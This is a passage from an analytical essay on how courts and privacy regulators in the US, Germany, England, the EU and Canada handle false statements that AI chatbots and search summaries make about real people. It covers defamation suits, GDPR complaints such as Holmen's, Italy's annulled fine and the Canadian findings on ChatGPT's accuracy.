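Starbuck and Keene both have a way round this difficulty because they had complained beforehand. Starbuck first wrote to Google publicly on X in December 2023, after its older chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day and corresponded with him for some weeks, then told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came after them.

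Adams held that this was enough for the case to proceed. Actual malice must exist in the minds of the people responsible for a publication, and Google argued that its engineers, not its lawyers, were in charge of its models. Adams replied that building and managing such tools is a team effort, and that she could not assume, without evidence, that the legal department had no part in policing their output. She also counted the allegation that the AI invented its sources toward actual malice, since courts have treated fabrication as a sign of it.

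One of Starbuck's arguments is much less persuasive. He alleges that Google's AI produced a confession of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google says he used manipulative prompts to get it. Adams called the theory sensational but kept it in the case because the system might understand its own design and have reported it accurately. A model's account of why it was built is no more reliable than its other output, and leading questions can easily produce a confession. Starbuck's letters are far better evidence. At trial he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that his complaint did not have to meet.

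Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October 2026, also focuses on notice. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error". According to Keene, Google still showed a new AI Overview in June 2026 stating that he was serving a life sentence, and another in September calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Durkin has treated Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. He seeks at least 2.5 million dollars on the first page of the complaint and apparently 250 million on a later one. Google had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny reported the filing.

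Neither court has had to decide how much a company learns from a complaint. A newspaper that reprints a story after a correction request knows exactly what is wrong with it. But a model writes a new text each time, so Google can't know from a letter about an invented sexual assault that its AI will later invent a shooting. Still, a company that has received several letters about one person surely knows that its system is unreliable about that person, and it is fair to call the company reckless if it keeps answering questions about them without any change. Whether it had a practical way to prevent the next false answer will matter too. Google said that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring this.

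### Harm

Walters said in his deposition that the false text had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for any actual loss. That alone would have defeated his claim. Many states presume some damage when a defendant falsely accuses a person of a crime, a rule known as defamation per se, but Cason held that Walters's admission had rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first and he never did.

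The harm Starbuck claims is largely fear. He says that he worries about a revenge attack on his family, that the murder of the commentator Charlie Kirk made this worry worse, and that police arrested someone for threatening to kill him. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, applied and that it does not presume damages. Adams found that the claim survived even if Tennessee law applied, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. This is encouraging for people like Holmen and Bernklau, whose documented harm is mainly distress, but they would still need to show that someone else had read the false claims about them.

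Wolf River Electric has the clearest evidence of financial loss, because customers explained their decisions and the company recorded their explanations. It alleges that AI Overviews falsely told people searching for it that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company, and cited sources that contained no such claim. Reason's *Large Libel Models* quotes the complaint's list of lost business. On 3 March 2025, a customer ended a $39,680 contract, mentioning lawsuits that came up when he searched for the company on Google. The next day, another customer turned down a $26,400 proposal for the same reason.

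So far, the parties in that case have mostly argued about which court should hear it. Google moved it from Minnesota state court to federal court, and in January 2026 the federal judge sent it back because Google had missed a deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google defamed the company.

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Websites in the United States rarely have to defend themselves against libel claims over what their users write, because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about Ilse Varnholt on a forum, she can sue the author but not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the service itself helped create or develop.

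The obvious reading of Section 230 is that it doesn't cover a fabricated biography, because no other person provided the false information. Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer take this view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a specialist in tort law, agrees with him that companies offering language models are substantially more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms.

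No court has yet ruled on Section 230 in the cases described here. Cason did not rely on it in Walters, and it was not one of the three arguments in Google's motion against Starbuck. Google assumed for the purposes of that motion that AI output can be defamatory. The companies may think a Section 230 argument is weak, or they may be saving it for a more favorable case.

AI companies would have a better defense if a search-grounded answer stuck closely to its sources. Sergii Grybniak's suits show where that defense might fail. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto assets without registering them. A court found against him on registration but not on fraud, and he later settled without admitting anything. He complains that Google's AI and X's chatbot Grok both said that a federal court had held him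 responsible for fraud or deception. If the systems had only repeated the SEC's press release, the companies could argue that the information came from someone else, but the systems appear to have added the court finding themselves. Volokh notes that newspapers often face similar claims for overstating what a document says.

A Section 230 defence would be hard to make against a private person with no online record, because there is usually no third party who could have provided the false statement. The defence would be a bigger obstacle for someone suing because a model had repeated a real forum rumour about them.

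### Rulings outside the United States

German courts have been quicker to hold AI companies responsible. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a preliminary injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26) at the request of two local publishing companies. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that when a person searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", an AI Overview falsely associated the companies with scams. The articles it linked to did not support this. ASIS International reports that the publishers had sent Google a formal demand earlier that year to stop, but Google had not corrected the text.

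The court decided that an AI Overview is a new statement by Google, which makes Google a direct infringer and not merely an intermediary (Reason, *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*). Google had argued that the content was not its own, an argument that has some merit for an ordinary search engine, which lists pages that other people wrote. The court also rejected the disclaimer defence. According to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026), it held that telling people to double-check the results is not enough to escape liability for them. That is a more sensible rule than making the reader responsible, particularly when the summary appears above the links a reader would need to check it.

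The ruling is preliminary, and Google is contesting it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). An appeal court could still disagree, especially about how broadly the reasoning applies. The reasoning fits a chatbot that answers from training alone at least as well as it fits an AI Overview, because the chatbot's operator has no linked pages to blame.

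The Regional Court of Hamburg had reached a similar result in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary order against Elon Musk's company xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, had falsely claimed in a post on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Publication was not in doubt, because the post was public.

Both German orders protected organisations, but injunctions would suit private people well too. An injunction requires a company to stop spreading a claim, and under German law a claimant can get one without proving negligence or financial loss. Bernklau mainly wanted Copilot to stop calling him a child abuser, so an injunction would have been more useful to him than a damages claim.

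English law falls somewhere between German and American law. Claimants don't have to prove fault, and the defendant has the burden of proving that a statement is true. But claimants must show serious harm, actual or likely, and the UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that this depends on the statement's actual effect as well as the meaning of its words. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media law blog Inforrm, thinks Walters would have struggled in England because only one person read the statement and that person did not believe it. She adds that English courts have not yet decided who publishes an AI system's output, and that an audience is difficult to measure when each user may see different text.

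Holmen would probably fail the test because he knows of no other reader, even though the accusation is extremely serious. The First Nation that cancelled MacIsaac's concert believed the story and acted on it, which is much closer to the evidence an English court would look for. A single reader might be enough if that reader were an employer who withdrew a job offer. Tedone expects that as people trust AI systems more, it will become harder to assume that users know better than to believe their output.

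### Are private people better placed to sue?

In one respect, a defamation suit is easier for a private individual in the United States, who usually has to prove only negligence, whereas Walters, Starbuck and Keene all had to prove actual malice or will have to. The law is more lenient with private people partly because they can't easily rebut false claims in public. Walters could correct the record on a radio programme that, by his own account, reaches 1.2 million people in every 15-minute segment.

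This advantage is limited. Cason found that Walters had not proved negligence either, so a private person with the same evidence would also have lost. Proving negligence means showing what a careful AI company would have done, which probably requires an expert witness and access to the defendant's internal documents. Few people can pay for that, and even Hood, who had lawyers, named cost as his main reason for giving up.

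Private people have a harder time than public figures proving publication and harm. Many people ask chatbots about a national activist, and some tell him what they read, but hardly anyone asks about a school bookkeeper, and those who do may have good reasons to keep quiet. People who never see the text also can't complain about it, and a complaint is the best way to prove fault because it puts the company on notice.

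None of the rulings so far concerns a wholly private person. Walters, Starbuck and Keene are public figures to some degree, Battle had a professional reputation under a trade name, and the other decisions involve companies or a campaign group. The findings on disclaimers and on who is speaking should also apply to private people, because they depend on the product, not the person described. The findings on fault apply less well to private people, and no court has yet examined a negligence claim from an ordinary person supported by a competent expert.

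Murray's suit may be the first real test. He appears to be a private man, and he alleges the sort of harm that is missing from most of the documented cases. In his complaint, quoted in Reason, he says that strangers in shops and petrol stations have questioned him about "charges", that his partner's family confronted him, and that clients cancelled contracts until he faced bankruptcy. He also alleges that the mother of the people who cleaned his home stopped them from going there, called him a sex offender and admitted telling others in town. If he can prove even part of this, he will have no difficulty proving publication or harm, but he would still need to show that Google was negligent.

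His case also suggests that a private person's chances depend on which product made the false statement. An AI Overview can reach everybody in a town who searches for a name, and they will talk to each other, while a chatbot's answer may reach only one person. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about Ilse Varnholt, reads that she went to prison for fraud, and lets the flat to somebody else. She has a false statement, a reader who believed it and a real loss, which is more than Walters had. To sue, she would need the landlord to admit what happened and to have kept the text, because the chatbot may not produce it again.

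## Complaints under European data protection law

If Ilse Varnholt lived in the European Union, the GDPR would let her complain to her national data protection authority without the landlord's help, even if no one else had read the false statement. She would have to show that the company handled personal data about her, that the data were wrong, and that it did not correct them, but not that the company was negligent or that anyone thinks less of her.

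A complaint is also much cheaper than a lawsuit. The authority investigates free of charge, and a non-profit organisation can represent the complainant. Walters lost his lawsuit partly because he could not say what a careful AI company would have done differently. But under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the company must be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles.

Fault still matters to some extent, because a company that has taken "every reasonable step", as the accuracy principle requires, has a defence. Complainants receive no part of any fine, which goes to the state. To get compensation, they have to claim it in court and prove that they suffered damage. As far as is publicly known, no European authority has yet made a final ruling on whether a chatbot's false statement about a person breaches the accuracy principle.

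### Olejnik and Schrems

Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy and security researcher, made one of the first complaints. ChatGPT had written a biography of him that gave the wrong title and year for one of his papers, and another answer credited him with several articles he had not written. He could complain under the GDPR simply because the information was wrong, even though a wrong paper title does not harm a person's reputation and so would not support a defamation claim.

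In March 2023 Olejnik asked OpenAI to correct the biography and to tell him what data it had about him. According to his lawyer's *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023), OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the request by stopping ChatGPT from answering questions that contained Olejnik's name. In April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name.

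Gawronski complained to the Polish data protection authority that August. He argued that Olejnik had asked for rectification under Article 16 but received a restriction under Article 18, which he had never requested. This is a fair reading of Article 16. But the accuracy principle allows a company to erase wrong data instead of correcting them, so a block that reliably removed the false statement might come close to satisfying that principle. Gawronski counters that OpenAI only stopped showing the data to users and did not erase any of them.

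He also proposed a filter that would check ChatGPT's output against a database of corrections, at least for errors that people had reported. He thought a company that can block a name can build such a filter. But this is harder than blocking a name, because the filter has to detect a false claim however the model phrases it.

OpenAI's answer to the request for data covered account details, billing information, chat history and similar data, but not personal data in the training material. A private person who had never opened an account would learn almost nothing from such a reply, even if ChatGPT's output described them as a criminal.

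Part of Gawronski's evidence is ChatGPT's own explanation that it had worked out Olejnik's gender from sources including photographs. That part is as weak as the AI "confession" in Starbuck's suit.

noyb brought the next complaint in April 2024, to the Austrian authority, on behalf of its founder Max Schrems, a well-known privacy campaigner. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block it only by blocking everything else about him as well. LexisNexis' *noyb lodges EU GDPR complaint with Austrian DSB against OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI also conceded that it could not explain where the data came from, and that it described factual accuracy in language models as "an area of active research".

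Blocking all output about a public figure is a poor remedy, because it hides a great deal of true information that people have good reason to look up. It hides much less of this information when the subject is a private person, such as a school bookkeeper. OpenAI's usual offer of a block may therefore suit private people better than it suited Olejnik or Schrems, provided the block works.

### The Holmen complaint

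noyb filed its complaint for Holmen in Oslo on 20 March 2025. Of the three complainants, only Holmen is a fully private person, and only he faced a grave accusation. Norway is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), where the GDPR also applies.

noyb argues that ChatGPT's text was about Holmen because it named him and included his home town and the number of his sons. The text falsely called him a murderer, so noyb concludes that OpenAI breached the accuracy principle. noyb adds that OpenAI in essence admits this by warning users that output may not accurately reflect "real people, places, or facts".

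noyb does not give enough support for its conclusion that OpenAI breached data protection law. A false answer does not prove that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable step, and noyb does not identify one that would have prevented the story. A warning that errors happen is not an admission of a breach. The template reply that OpenAI sent Holmen after it knew about the story is better evidence.

noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggests a fine.

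To fine-tune the model to describe Arve Hjalmar Holmen accurately, OpenAI would have to teach it his real biography, which he may not want strangers to read. In 2024, the model should have answered "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" by saying it didn't know. An order requiring that answer would protect him, and most private people, better than one requiring an accurate biography.

noyb devotes more of the complaint to which authority should decide it than to accuracy. Under the GDPR, a single national regulator, the lead authority, handles a company's cross-border cases, and the location of the company's main or only establishment in the EEA determines which regulator that is. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. OpenAI's establishment is in Dublin. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for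 many of the world's leading technology companies.

noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably "pro forma". It had found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer roles, and it maintained that people in the United States made the decisions about the model. Gawronski had argued much the same for Olejnik, citing a 2019 decision in which the French authority fined Google directly because Google's Irish company had no say over how it used the data.

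Despite this argument, the case moved from Norway to Ireland. The case log published by noyb (2025) shows that the Irish authority had become the lead by 30 June 2025. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, also reports that Ireland is handling the complaint. The complaint is still pending.

### Is an invented statement personal data?

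The GDPR's wording implies that false information about a person can be personal data. This weakens any argument by OpenAI that the regulation doesn't apply because a murder that never happened isn't information about Holmen. Article 16 gives people a right to correct "inaccurate personal data", which would make little sense if false information could not be personal data. The EU's data protection regulators took the same view in a 2007 opinion, under the law that preceded the GDPR.

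Jansen and Meyerdierks suggest that a fabricated statement counts as personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. This distinction is sensible because if a user asks for a crime story and the model happens to name the murderer Arve Holmen, readers have no reason to connect the character with a man in Trondheim. ChatGPT, however, presented its story about the real Holmen as fact, in answer to a question about who he was.

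A statement may also appear factual without identifying anyone, as Binns and Edwards's sentence about Mia Müller was meant to show. Holmen has a strong case on this point because of the details ChatGPT got right. Someone with a common name and a wholly invented life story has a weaker one. The less a false biography resembles its subject, the more easily the company can say that it concerns somebody else. Regulators could avoid this perverse result by looking at the user's question as well as the answer.

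### Does the model itself contain personal data?

European authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that the weights do not, because they record only statistical relationships between tokens. In its view, a developer who only stores the finished model is not storing personal data, and people can exercise their GDPR rights over a chatbot's output but not over the model.

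The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024. The Irish authority had requested the opinion, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The board decided that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining data about people in the training material, whether by extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the French authority regards assessing whether a model is anonymous as a legal obligation for anyone who trains one on personal data.

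The European Data Protection Board's test is better than the Hamburg data protection authority's because it depends on what people can get out of a model. The Hamburg authority is right that a model doesn't keep a separate record for each person. But if a model reliably produces someone's real address when asked, it makes little practical difference that the address is spread over billions of numbers.

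Holmen can complain under either position, since both accept that the GDPR can apply to output, but the dispute affects what he can demand. If the weights contain data about his family, he has a case for making OpenAI change the model; otherwise, he may be entitled only to a filter on the output. People who appear nowhere in the training data may be entitled only to a filter even under the board's test, because it covers only data the model learned in training.

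### How accurate does a text generator have to be?

Article 5(1)(d) requires accuracy to be judged "having regard to the purposes" for which an organisation uses the data. AI companies can try to use this phrase to argue for a lower standard. OpenAI told Olejnik that ChatGPT is designed to produce conversational text by predicting the next most likely word, which may not be the most accurate one. If the purpose is to produce plausible conversation, a false but plausible statement is consistent with it. The European regulators' ChatGPT taskforce accepted part of this argument in its 2024 report, which said that the purpose of training ChatGPT is not necessarily to provide accurate information.

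ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the taskforce's view that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as factually accurate, including answers about individuals. The defence that ChatGPT is only meant to produce plausible text works for a short story or a brainstorming session, but not for a question about who somebody is. OpenAI's later addition of web search makes that defence harder to believe, because producing merely plausible text doesn't require searching the web.

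Even Gawronski doesn't claim the duty is absolute. According to a legal commentary he quotes, organisations need not search systematically for errors but should respond when someone points one out. If regulators adopt that standard, they might excuse a company for the first false biography of a person but hold it responsible for failing to deal with a complaint about it. Prior complaints would then matter much as they do in American libel suits, and private people would face the same drawback.

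OpenAI also told Olejnik that it warns users about false output, both on screen and in its terms of use. The taskforce concluded that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. They help a company meet its separate duty of transparency. A warning can change the outcome of a libel case, because the claim depends on what a reader would understand, but the accuracy principle concerns the data itself, which a warning does not correct. The taskforce's views were only preliminary and don't bind the Irish authority.

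### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy took the strongest action against OpenAI. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, imposed an emergency ban on OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy (*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). A security failure had just let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting training data on such a scale and did not check users' ages. Gawronski notes a further objection, that the data OpenAI processed were incorrect.

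The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April on several conditions, including that people, with or without an account, should be able to have false output about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. By the time of Olejnik's complaint, OpenAI's privacy policy said that people could request corrections but that OpenAI might not be able to make them in every case. It offered to remove their information from ChatGPT's output instead. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with several other quick changes, including a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. The emergency ban probably did more for people whom ChatGPT misdescribes than the later fine did.

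That fine, of €15 million, came with an order to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante penalised OpenAI for not reporting the security failure to it, not showing a legal basis for training, giving inadequate privacy information, not checking ages and not carrying out an earlier information campaign. Inaccurate output was not among the grounds, so the fine would have set no precedent on false biographies even if it had been upheld. The Garante had sent Ireland the parts of the case that it considered ongoing. The judgment does not specify which parts these were, but accuracy may well have been one of them, since ChatGPT was still producing false statements about people.

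It did not survive, and the order of events explains why.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, with no establishment in the EEA |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up its Irish company |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's authority recognises the Irish company, which makes it the lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the fine |
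| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls it |

The Garante argued that the breaches it fined had ended before February 2024, while OpenAI still had no lead authority and every national regulator could act. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main establishment in the EEA before the final decision. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, and she reasoned that "mainly" does not exclude finished ones. She also pointed out that if jurisdiction depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the merits before knowing who was entitled to decide them.

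Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unconvincing. They argue that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's establishment in Dublin, so it may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed, in which case nobody could punish that conduct. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU establishment and that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all of those cases by opening an EU office a month before the first fine.

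This gap matters less for false biographies than for a one-off security failure. Holmen's exchange with ChatGPT was in August 2024, after Ireland had become the lead authority, so his case falls to the Irish authority on either view. The gap affects Olejnik's 2023 case more, although he can argue that the breach continues until OpenAI corrects the error.

The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was proportionate. According to PPC Land (2026), it is now up to Ireland, at least in principle, to decide these questions. When Cross-Border Data Forum wrote about the judgment in March, the Garante had not said whether it would appeal. The Garante has "temporarily removed" its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), according to a notice on the decision's web page.

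### What the Irish authority has done

The AI work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission has mostly concerned questions other than false statements about people. The commission persuaded Meta to pause training its models on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and went to court to stop X from using such posts to train Grok. The section on OpenAI in its *Annual Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as booking a table, and the clearer notices that OpenAI added at the commission's request. The September 2026 report on AI supervision has chapters on transparency, legal basis, objections, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy. The commission's latest announcement, *Statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), dates from 4 December.

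Supervising new products is separate from ruling on complaints, so this record doesn't show how Ireland will decide Holmen's complaint. It does suggest that accuracy has not been a priority. noyb had predicted this when it accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" in Dublin. However, other national authorities can object to Ireland's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board settles disputes. According to PPC Land, this procedure raised the Irish fine against WhatsApp to €225 million in 2021.

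Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed one complaint against OpenAI with a settlement. The complaint concerned access to data rather than accuracy, but it shows how such cases can end. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), a person complained to the Dutch authority in October 2023 that OpenAI had not properly answered a request for their data. The Dutch authority passed the case to the Commission six months later, and the Commission wrote to OpenAI nearly six months after that.

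OpenAI said that its training data don't link information to identities and that it has no index for finding everything about one person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but had not found the complainant's. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The complainant was dissatisfied with OpenAI's first answer but did not respond when the authority later asked whether the outcome was acceptable. Under Irish law, the authority treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn.

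OpenAI's explanation is relevant to accuracy because a company that can't find everything its training data contain about a person can't easily trace the source of a false statement or show that it had no source. Searching for an email address is of little use to someone whom news articles or forum posts mention only by name.

Settlements like this are common. In 2025 the Irish authority notified other regulators of 163. A quick settlement may be what a private person wants, if it stops a chatbot from calling them a murderer, but it creates no rule for later complainants. If OpenAI blocked a name and the complainant stopped replying, no regulator would have to decide whether the block was enough.

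## The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT's accuracy about people

While Holmen's complaint was pending in Dublin, four Canadian privacy regulators finished a broader investigation of OpenAI. On 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their joint findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They examined whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to make ChatGPT's output about people accurate enough for its uses, and did not rule on any one person's false biography. All except Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had broken their accuracy rules.

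The case began in April 2023 with a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later the federal office closed that complaint, and the four regulators opened a wider investigation on their own initiative. It covered seven issues, including accuracy and people's ability to correct information about themselves.

### How the regulators gathered evidence

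OpenAI's lawyers sent long written answers, including results from the company's own evaluations. Investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau. OpenAI refused their request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons.

Between November 2023 and May 2024, the investigators also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the federal office's technical laboratory, using them as ordinary users would. They recorded which warnings about accuracy appeared and how often, tried the tool for downloading personal data, and explored whom OpenAI treats as a public figure. They describe only one error about a person from these tests. ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and kept confirming the link when the tester asked again. Someone with no other source would naturally check an answer by asking again,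 but here that only made the false claim look more reliable. This was a single exchange about a person with a professional record, however, and the regulators did not publish how many questions they asked about people or what share of the answers were wrong.

The regulators also cited press reports about Hood, Turley, Schrems and Holmen, and a fake biography that ChatGPT had written of the newsletter author Luiza Jarovsky. They used such reports as illustrations, not as evidence for their findings. Yet their statement that they found wrong claims about private individuals in the models' output seems to refer mainly to these cases. Only Holmen is clearly a private person, and his exchange with ChatGPT took place in August 2024. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5 by then, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*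 (2026). The evidence that these two models misdescribed private people is therefore weaker than the regulators' wording suggests.

### Accurate enough for what?

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for its purposes. Alberta's law requires a reasonable effort to meet a similar standard. Neither law requires perfect accuracy, so the accuracy required depends on what counts as the purpose.

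OpenAI gave the regulators much the same answer it had given Olejnik, that its models exist to produce relevant text. The regulators looked instead at the uses OpenAI permits, which include asking for somebody's biography and getting help with employment decisions. An error that does little damage in a wedding speech could lead to someone being denied a home if it appears in the assessment of their housing application. The regulators' reading is better, because a company should consider the uses it permits when deciding how accurate its product needs to be.

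The regulators reasoned that users must know how accurate ChatGPT is about people before they can judge whether an answer is good enough for their purpose. OpenAI could not tell users this because it had not measured it. When the regulators asked for internal statistics, the company pointed to an outside study in which ChatGPT had a hallucination rate of 3%, the lowest among leading AI services. That study tested how often models add false statements when they summarise a supplied document. It is very weak evidence of how accurately ChatGPT answers questions without a document to consult, such as who Ilse Varnholt is.

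When questioned further, OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about individuals. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), the Alberta edition of the findings, records one exception in a footnote. OpenAI had run evaluations to address false criminal claims that ChatGPT made about certain people. The company deserves credit for examining the gravest kind of fabrication, but these evaluations also show that it could have tested output about people more widely.

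The regulators had OpenAI's published results for nine other categories, such as history, mathematics and code. GPT-4 was right in roughly 70 to 80% of cases, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. The regulators calculated that between 20 and 50% of answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and the subject. OpenAI objected that these tests were never meant to represent ChatGPT's overall accuracy or its accuracy about people. It was right, so the range is not an error rate for biographies. The regulators' narrower point still holds, because OpenAI had no evidence that ChatGPT's answers about people were any better.

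### Warnings and sources

OpenAI also relied on its warnings. The permanent one read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the box where users type and away from the answer. Some answers contained their own caveats, such as the date when the training data ended. In some of the tests, these appeared only in the first reply, even when the user logged out and later resumed the conversation. None of the warnings indicated how accurate ChatGPT was about people. The regulators added that without a source, users had no practical way to check a claim, which might have come from any website or from none.

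Much of the accuracy finding therefore concerns what OpenAI told its users. A larger warning would not have changed the story about Holmen. The Canadian investigators gave warnings more weight than the European taskforce did, because a user who knows the limits of an answer can choose a suitable use for it. Warnings help careful users in this way, but they do much less for a private person whose landlord ignores them.

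Even so, the findings list steps a careful company could have taken, and neither Walters's lawsuit nor noyb's complaint had such a list. OpenAI could have measured ChatGPT's accuracy about people before launch, put clearer warnings where users would see them, and linked ChatGPT's claims to sources. The findings don't bind an American court or the Irish authority, but a claimant's lawyer could point to them.

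### Why the outcome depends on the law

Each regulator applied its own statute, and the duty of accuracy is much narrower in two of the provinces.

| Law | When the accuracy duty applies | Finding on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal (PIPEDA) | To personal information generally, as far as its purposes require | OpenAI broke the law |
| Alberta | When an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information | OpenAI broke the law |
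| British Columbia | When the organisation is likely to use the information for a decision about the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | OpenAI broke the law where either happened |
| Quebec | When a business uses the information for a decision about the person | No finding |

If ChatGPT falsely tells someone that Ilse Varnholt went to prison, the duty of accuracy under the federal and Alberta laws doesn't depend on who that person is. In British Columbia, the duty would probably cover an answer given to a letting agency, because it is another organisation, but not one given to a neighbour. Quebec's regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people. If a Quebec landlord turned Varnholt down because of the answer, the duty would seem to fall on the landlord's business and not on OpenAI. The British Columbia and Quebec laws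 are therefore least useful to people who fear gossip more than a formal rejection.

All four regulators, including Quebec's, found OpenAI at fault on accountability because it released ChatGPT before establishing how accurate its output about people was. They quoted an OpenAI cofounder who had told the press, "Our biggest concern was around factuality, because the model likes to fabricate things." The cofounder said OpenAI went ahead because limited tests suggested its model was slightly more factual than others already available. OpenAI did not dispute the quotation but said the regulators should not rely on it. The regulators replied that it showed OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with risks it knew about. In Walters, by contrast, OpenAI's standing relative to its industry had helped it defeat the negligence claim.

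### Correcting and deleting false information

All four regulators also found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete information about themselves. People can request a correction by email or through an online portal, providing links to the chats and explaining what is wrong. OpenAI then checks that the information is about that person and that the model produces it, and considers whether the person is a public figure.

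If OpenAI confirms the error, it may try to fine-tune the model. If that isn't feasible, it adds the person's name or another verified detail to a blocklist. Filters check both questions and answers for the listed item, and stop ChatGPT from responding or from showing the item. The regulators accepted that such a name block may be the only workable alternative, because ChatGPT doesn't take its answers from a database of facts that OpenAI could correct.

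Their main objection was that OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information when it can't verify that it belongs to the person asking, which is a common difficulty for people who share a name. The company gave no figures on how often this happens. Verification makes sense for a leaked telephone number, which usually belongs to one person, but it is hard to see how a woman with a common name could prove that an invented conviction was about her and not a namesake. The federal office suggested, when discussing access requests, that information OpenAI can't link to one individual may not be that individual's personal information. Binns and Edwards's Mia Müller would face the same problem in Canada.

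Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and companies may not keep personal information longer than they need it. OpenAI said it could not remove one person's information from a trained model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of a single passage spreads through the model. OpenAI instead blocks the information in ChatGPT's output and filters it out of future training. It may refuse to do this for public figures, by which it generally means people with a Wikipedia page. Few private people have one, so this exception should rarely apply to them.

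During the investigation, OpenAI introduced two new methods. After a correction request, it can steer ChatGPT towards a web search whenever somebody asks about that person. It can also block one false or private detail about a public figure and leave the rest available. The federal office accepted these and OpenAI's other measures as adequate. Both methods were plainly designed for people with a public record, since a web search only helps if there are pages about the person, and the regulators describe the selective block only for public figures. Ilse Varnholt would still have to ask for a full name block, and OpenAI would have to verify her claim first.

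### What OpenAI disputed and what it promised

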